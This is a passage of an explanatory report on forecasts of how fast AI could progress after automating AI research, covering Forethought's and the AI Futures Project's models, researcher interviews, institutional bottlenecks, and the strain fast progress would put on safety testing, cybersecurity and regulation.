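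The feedback matters more over the shorter periods relevant to a hard takeoff. Fitting three years of progress into four months would take an 18-fold speed-up. The chance of that is 21 per cent if the initial speed stays constant and about 40 per cent in the full model.

There is little evidence for the assumed speed. Five AI researchers who considered the scenario thought overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which implies a factor of 10 for software. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. The AI Futures Project, which produced the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, asked researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute. The typical answer was 40 per cent, which led, with some further assumptions, to a factor of 21. Forethought's median of 8 is more cautious than any of these,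 but all are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

Forethought also gave a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after the initial boost, with a median estimate of 1.2 for the returns to research effort. It later conceded that fixed training compute might halve these returns. That would bring the median to 0.6, and progress would then slow down from its initial speed. The 60 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year might still hold, because it hardly depends on acceleration, but the 40 per cent chance of the same progress in four months would fall.

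Even in the most favourable case, software can improve only so far. Forethought guesses that it could improve by a factor of between a million and 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. Making thirty years of progress in one year would need a radically new approach to AI. Forethought also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

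### Why the AI Futures forecast became slower

The AI Futures Project has usually expected faster change than Forethought, whose model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its own model and lengthened its forecast of the takeoff, for a reason close to the cost argument. The earlier version assumed that better algorithms took effect at once. The new one simulates the training run of the leading AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

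The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Eli Lifland shortened the takeoff, mainly because AI would also speed up the design and production of chips. Another forecaster capped the takeoff's length in most simulations for the same reason, but in a quarter of them set a minimum of six months from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI. The minimum accounts for research steps that have to happen one after another and that the model may leave out. The model left out retraining until recently, so the forecaster suspects that other steps are missing too.

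The start of this window is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI makes coding at leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. If AI currently speeds up coding by only 4 per cent, Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

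Forethought assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or deal with legal risks. The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. Both estimate how quickly the step could happen if everybody hurried. Forethought also assumes fixed hardware, which makes its estimate longer, since laboratories would keep adding chips.

### What researchers expect

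*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised doubts about explosive growth, mostly for technical reasons such as a shortage of compute.

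Researchers at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often thought automating research would need new ideas. Laboratory staff said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, while sceptics pointed out that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Some academics said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career.

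Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch's tests a year later support them. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on the subject or another participant had recommended them. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons on each side than of how many researchers hold each view. Two earlier interview studies were even smaller, with eight and five researchers.

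### Faster AI and slower institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They see such obstacles as something to study and reduce, perhaps by replacing some tests with simulations, and not as proof that AI will have little effect.

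This forecast is about effects, so it is compatible with a hard takeoff in capability. An AI could go from human level to far beyond it in three months while drug trials took as long as ever.

The argument is most persuasive where a change needs the consent of patients, customers or officials. AI research inside a company needs much less such consent. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. If that happens, institutions could do little to slow the takeoff itself, because they might not know it was happening.

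Genewein and colleagues also think human-level AI is more likely to be followed by a series of great changes than by a single one. They describe four routes to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves itself. The third route could be quick, even though their definition of superintelligence is so demanding. If a laboratory could run millions of copies of a human-level AI and get them to cooperate well, the group might be more capable than any human organisation, even without a better model.

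Cost could keep the first superhuman systems rare for a while. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost at most about $250,000 in six years. They leave open how fast ability will rise. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the one before, a tenfold increase in effective compute every year brings only steady progress. Ability would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute.

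### What fits into a few months

If the step took only months, it would be shorter than many of the procedures people now use to keep technology safe. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took 11 weeks. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, Anthropic's models would make about two years of progress in that time, and the assessment would describe systems the company had long since replaced. Testers would have to rely on methods they had prepared and automated beforehand.

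Defenders against cyberattacks would lose time as well. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six to seven months earlier. That gap lets companies use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. If the whole field moved ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to about three weeks, and many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. The laboratories' own security matters too, because anyone who stole a model's weights would get its abilities without paying for the training. The AI Futures forecasters judge that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against today's AI agents.

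If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a law that took 18 months to pass would arrive after 15 years' worth of progress at the current rate. Governments could instead agree in advance on red lines, which are thresholds that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this would work. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One former laboratory researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, including reports on how far companies have automated their research, which would at least let governments know that the period of rapid progress had begun.
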